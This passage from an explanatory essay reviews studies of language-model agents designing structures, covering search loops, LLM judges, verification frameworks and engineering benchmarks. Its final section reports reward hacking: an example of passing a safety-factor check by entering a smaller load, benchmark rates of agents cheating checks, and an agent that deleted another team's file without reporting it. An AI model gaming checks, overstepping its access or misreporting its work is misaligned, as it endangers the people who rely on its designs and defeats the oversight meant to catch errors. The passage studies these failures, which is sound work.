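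A search can break a requirement that is missing from its checks, as PE-Loop's did with the beam rule. In PE-Loop's template, thicker columns make the beams deeper and shorten the span between columns. With columns 6 metres apart, 1.40-metre columns leave a span of 4.60 metres and beams 1.12 metres deep, a span-to-depth ratio of 4.1. At 1.45 metres the ratio is 3.9, which is too low. The search's checks set no minimum for this ratio, just as the optimized post's model set no minimum for the gap between its two failure loads. When Jiang and colleagues built the rule into the search, the share of attempts that passed the search's checks fell from 91% to 62%, because many designs had passed only by breaking the rule. The share that passed every check rose from 36% to 45%.

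Jiang and colleagues also tested four general-purpose coding agents, including OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code, on the same four language models. These agents could run the physics engine up to 15 times and decide when to stop. With DeepSeek's model, the agents used an average of 85 to 98% of their permitted runs when they produced a passing design, compared with 63% for PE-Loop. On a separate set of easier buildings, their designs contained 6 to 18% less concrete than those from a search program that used no language model. These results suggest that the agents kept trimming their designs after finding one that passed, although an agent could also use up its runs by finding its first passing design late.

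More searching didn't always help. When PE-Loop was allowed 25 calculations instead of 15, and an extra round of layout changes, its success rate on the search's own checks fell from 92% to 82%. Jiang and colleagues attribute the drop to the language model sometimes revising layouts that already worked.

None of the four language models was among the strongest available when the tests ran in September 2026, and three were their makers' fast versions. A stronger model might choose better layouts. It might also have learned the beam rule and follow it without a check.

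### Extra concrete or a better layout

On 59 of the easier buildings, PE-Loop and the search programs without a language model both passed the search's own checks about 98% of the time. On the wind test, PE-Loop's designs passed 72% of the time and the search programs' designs only 19 to 31%. PE-Loop's designs also contained 5.7% more concrete. The extra concrete may have served as a safety margin that the search programs had trimmed from their own designs, but these results alone don't establish that.

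Jiang and colleagues credit the language model with designs that generalize better to new loads, and they treat the extra concrete as a drawback they hope to reduce. The link to margins is an inference from their figures, not a claim they make, and the paper's appendix doesn't settle whether it is right, because material and layout changed together. The search programs varied the sizes of the structure's members, while PE-Loop's language model also decided whether to include a core or walls. A core usually resists sideways loads much better than the same amount of concrete spread among the columns. But PE-Loop's columns were thick too, with a median side of 1.275 metres against 0.95 to 1.20 metres for the coding agents. An extra 5.7% of concrete could explain such a large gap if many designs are right at a limit, because a few percent can then turn a lot of failures into passes.

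The experiment with the beam rule counts somewhat against the idea that more concrete was the cause. With the rule built in, the designs that passed the search's checks contained about 10% less concrete on average, yet 84% of them passed the earthquake test, up from 67%, and 87% passed the wind test, up from 77%. However, some buildings no longer had a passing design. These may have been the hardest ones, and losing them would raise the pass rates by itself.

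Whatever the cause, the search programs' designs show the risk of barely meeting limits. Nearly all of them met every limit the programs checked, but at least two-thirds then failed when the wind gusted.

### A language model as the judge

In another experiment, Jiang and colleagues used a language model instead of the physics engine to judge designs and left the rest of PE-Loop unchanged. The model received the brief, the code's limits and the design, but none of the calculated results. In 180 attempts it accepted 89 designs, of which 52 (58%) violated the code. A stronger model from the same developer accepted 72, of which 41 (57%) violated the code. When the physics engine judged the designs, 140 of the 180 attempts produced a compliant design.

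The judge was at a disadvantage in this comparison because nobody can reliably tell whether a tall building will sway too much without calculating it. A competent engineer without that calculation would refuse to approve the design. The judge accepted half of the designs it saw, so the experiment is better evidence of overconfidence than of an inability to understand structures.

*Automating structural reliability analysis with a multi-agent large language model framework* (Jeon, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes agents that estimate a structure's reliability index using the same division of work as PE-Loop. Language models set up the problem and explain the answer, but a conventional solver computes every number.

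### Smaller structures with strength to spare

Luo, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-driven closed-loop multi-agent large language model framework*, tried a similar loop on 44 beams, trusses and frames. Without feedback, 57% of the language models' designs met the code. In the full system, a checker reports which limits a design breaks and by how much, and the model can revise the design up to ten times. This raised compliance to 98.6%. The remaining failures, about six in 440 runs, were all frames with an unsuitable layout, which the system couldn't change. It marked them as failed and left the decision to the engineer.

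The loop also reduced the material by 5.8%, and the designs' lowest safety factors fell from an average of about 10.4 to 6.7. Luo and colleagues think that the models had been making structures too large and that the loop removed redundant strength. But without feedback, all the single-span beams met the code and none of the trusses or frames did, so some structures had far more strength than they needed while others had too little. The average safety factor can therefore fall while the structures as a group become safer.

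Even after the trimming, an average of 6.7 is far from failure, and the system's stopping rule may be part of the reason. Once a design meets the code, the system scores it out of 100 for safety, economy, structural efficiency and sustainability. It accepts the design if the total is at least 70 and safety and economy each reach their own threshold. Otherwise the language model proposes three variants and the system keeps the best. This is close to satisficing in Simon's sense, with 70 as the aspiration level, and it can leave strength that a search for the thinnest passing member would remove. Nobody tested the designs on loads that the checker hadn't used, so it isn't known whether the spare strength would have been useful.

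Luo and colleagues also worried that the model might sacrifice safety to save material, so they gave it rules against this, such as not shrinking a member when the safety score is low. When they removed these rules for nine of the structures, every design still met the code and the average score hardly changed. This is mildly reassuring, but the code checker was still in place and safety still counted towards the score.

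### Working on the right structure

A safety margin is of little use if the agent calculated it for the wrong structure. *StructureClaw* (Qin, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tests for this error with StructureClaw-Bench, a set of 150 scenarios. In 50 of them, an agent receives a complete description of a structure, such as a steel frame or a truss, and must build a computer model of it and analyse it. The model's members, supports and loads must match a reference, and the calculated results must agree as well.

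Nine language models with only generic tools produced a structural model in 87% of attempts, but only 22% of attempts passed every check. With a structural engineering workflow that added specialised guidance and validation, 83% passed. The best language model, GLM-5.2, reached 97%. The results show how easily an agent can produce a plausible-looking engineering calculation for the wrong structure, though the benchmark doesn't measure how much margin an agent leaves.

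Another 50 scenarios have faulty requests, such as ones with missing information or conflicting constraints. The right response is often to ask a question or to stop. The agents asked for clarification in 96% of the cases that called for it, and held back from an analysis in about 98% of the cases where they should have. They completed 83% of these scenarios without error. When a specification had an obvious gap, the agents usually noticed. The beam rule was a less obvious gap, because the buildings' specifications were complete enough to produce a design.

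### Passing the test without doing the task

An agent can also understand a specification's purpose and still satisfy only its test. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) defines reward hacking as satisfying a task's checks while violating its intent. An agent asked for a rod with a safety factor of 1.5 could do this by entering the machine's 10 kN load as 8 kN. The 8-millimetre rod would then pass with a calculated factor of almost 1.6, although its real factor would still be 1.26.

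Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which the AI security company launched in December 2026, reports how often agents cheat in this way on ordinary tasks. It covers 20 models and averages each model's rate over 25 scenarios. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs, Google's Gemini 4 Neon in 8.0% and Google's Gemini 4 Hydrogen in 18.6%. Google's older Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8%, and the seven models with the lowest rates all came from OpenAI and Anthropic (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent that had to free up space in storage shared by several teams deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

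Rates that differ this much, even between one company's models, suggest that cheating depends heavily on how developers train a model. The rates don't predict how often an agent would cheat when designing a bridge, because the scenarios are computing tasks and presumably offer tempting shortcuts more often than everyday work does. Counts of cheating can also be too low. The *Frontier AI Trends Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, describes its figures as lower bounds because the language model that reviews the agents' actions may miss some cases.

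The wording of the task may also matter. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents that worked in teams and could see one another's submissions. When the instructions said that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% of the agents cheated in the first round, before they had seen anyone else's work. An inspector who accepts work that meets a written specification applies much the same rule. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat succeed, 94% cheated. After an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% of agents still cheated.

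A satisficing agent that accepts any design that passes a test can still reward hack, although researchers often describe reward hacking as a danger of maximizing. The risk is greater on hard tasks, where legitimate solutions may be rarer than ways to cheat the test.

PE-Loop's language model could only propose changes to the building and could not alter the loads, the limits or the verdict, so it had little opportunity to cheat. A coding agent that prepares its own input files has more freedom, so somebody else should supply the loads and run the final check. That precaution would have caught the machine entered as 8 kN, but not the deep beams, which broke a rule missing from the checks.
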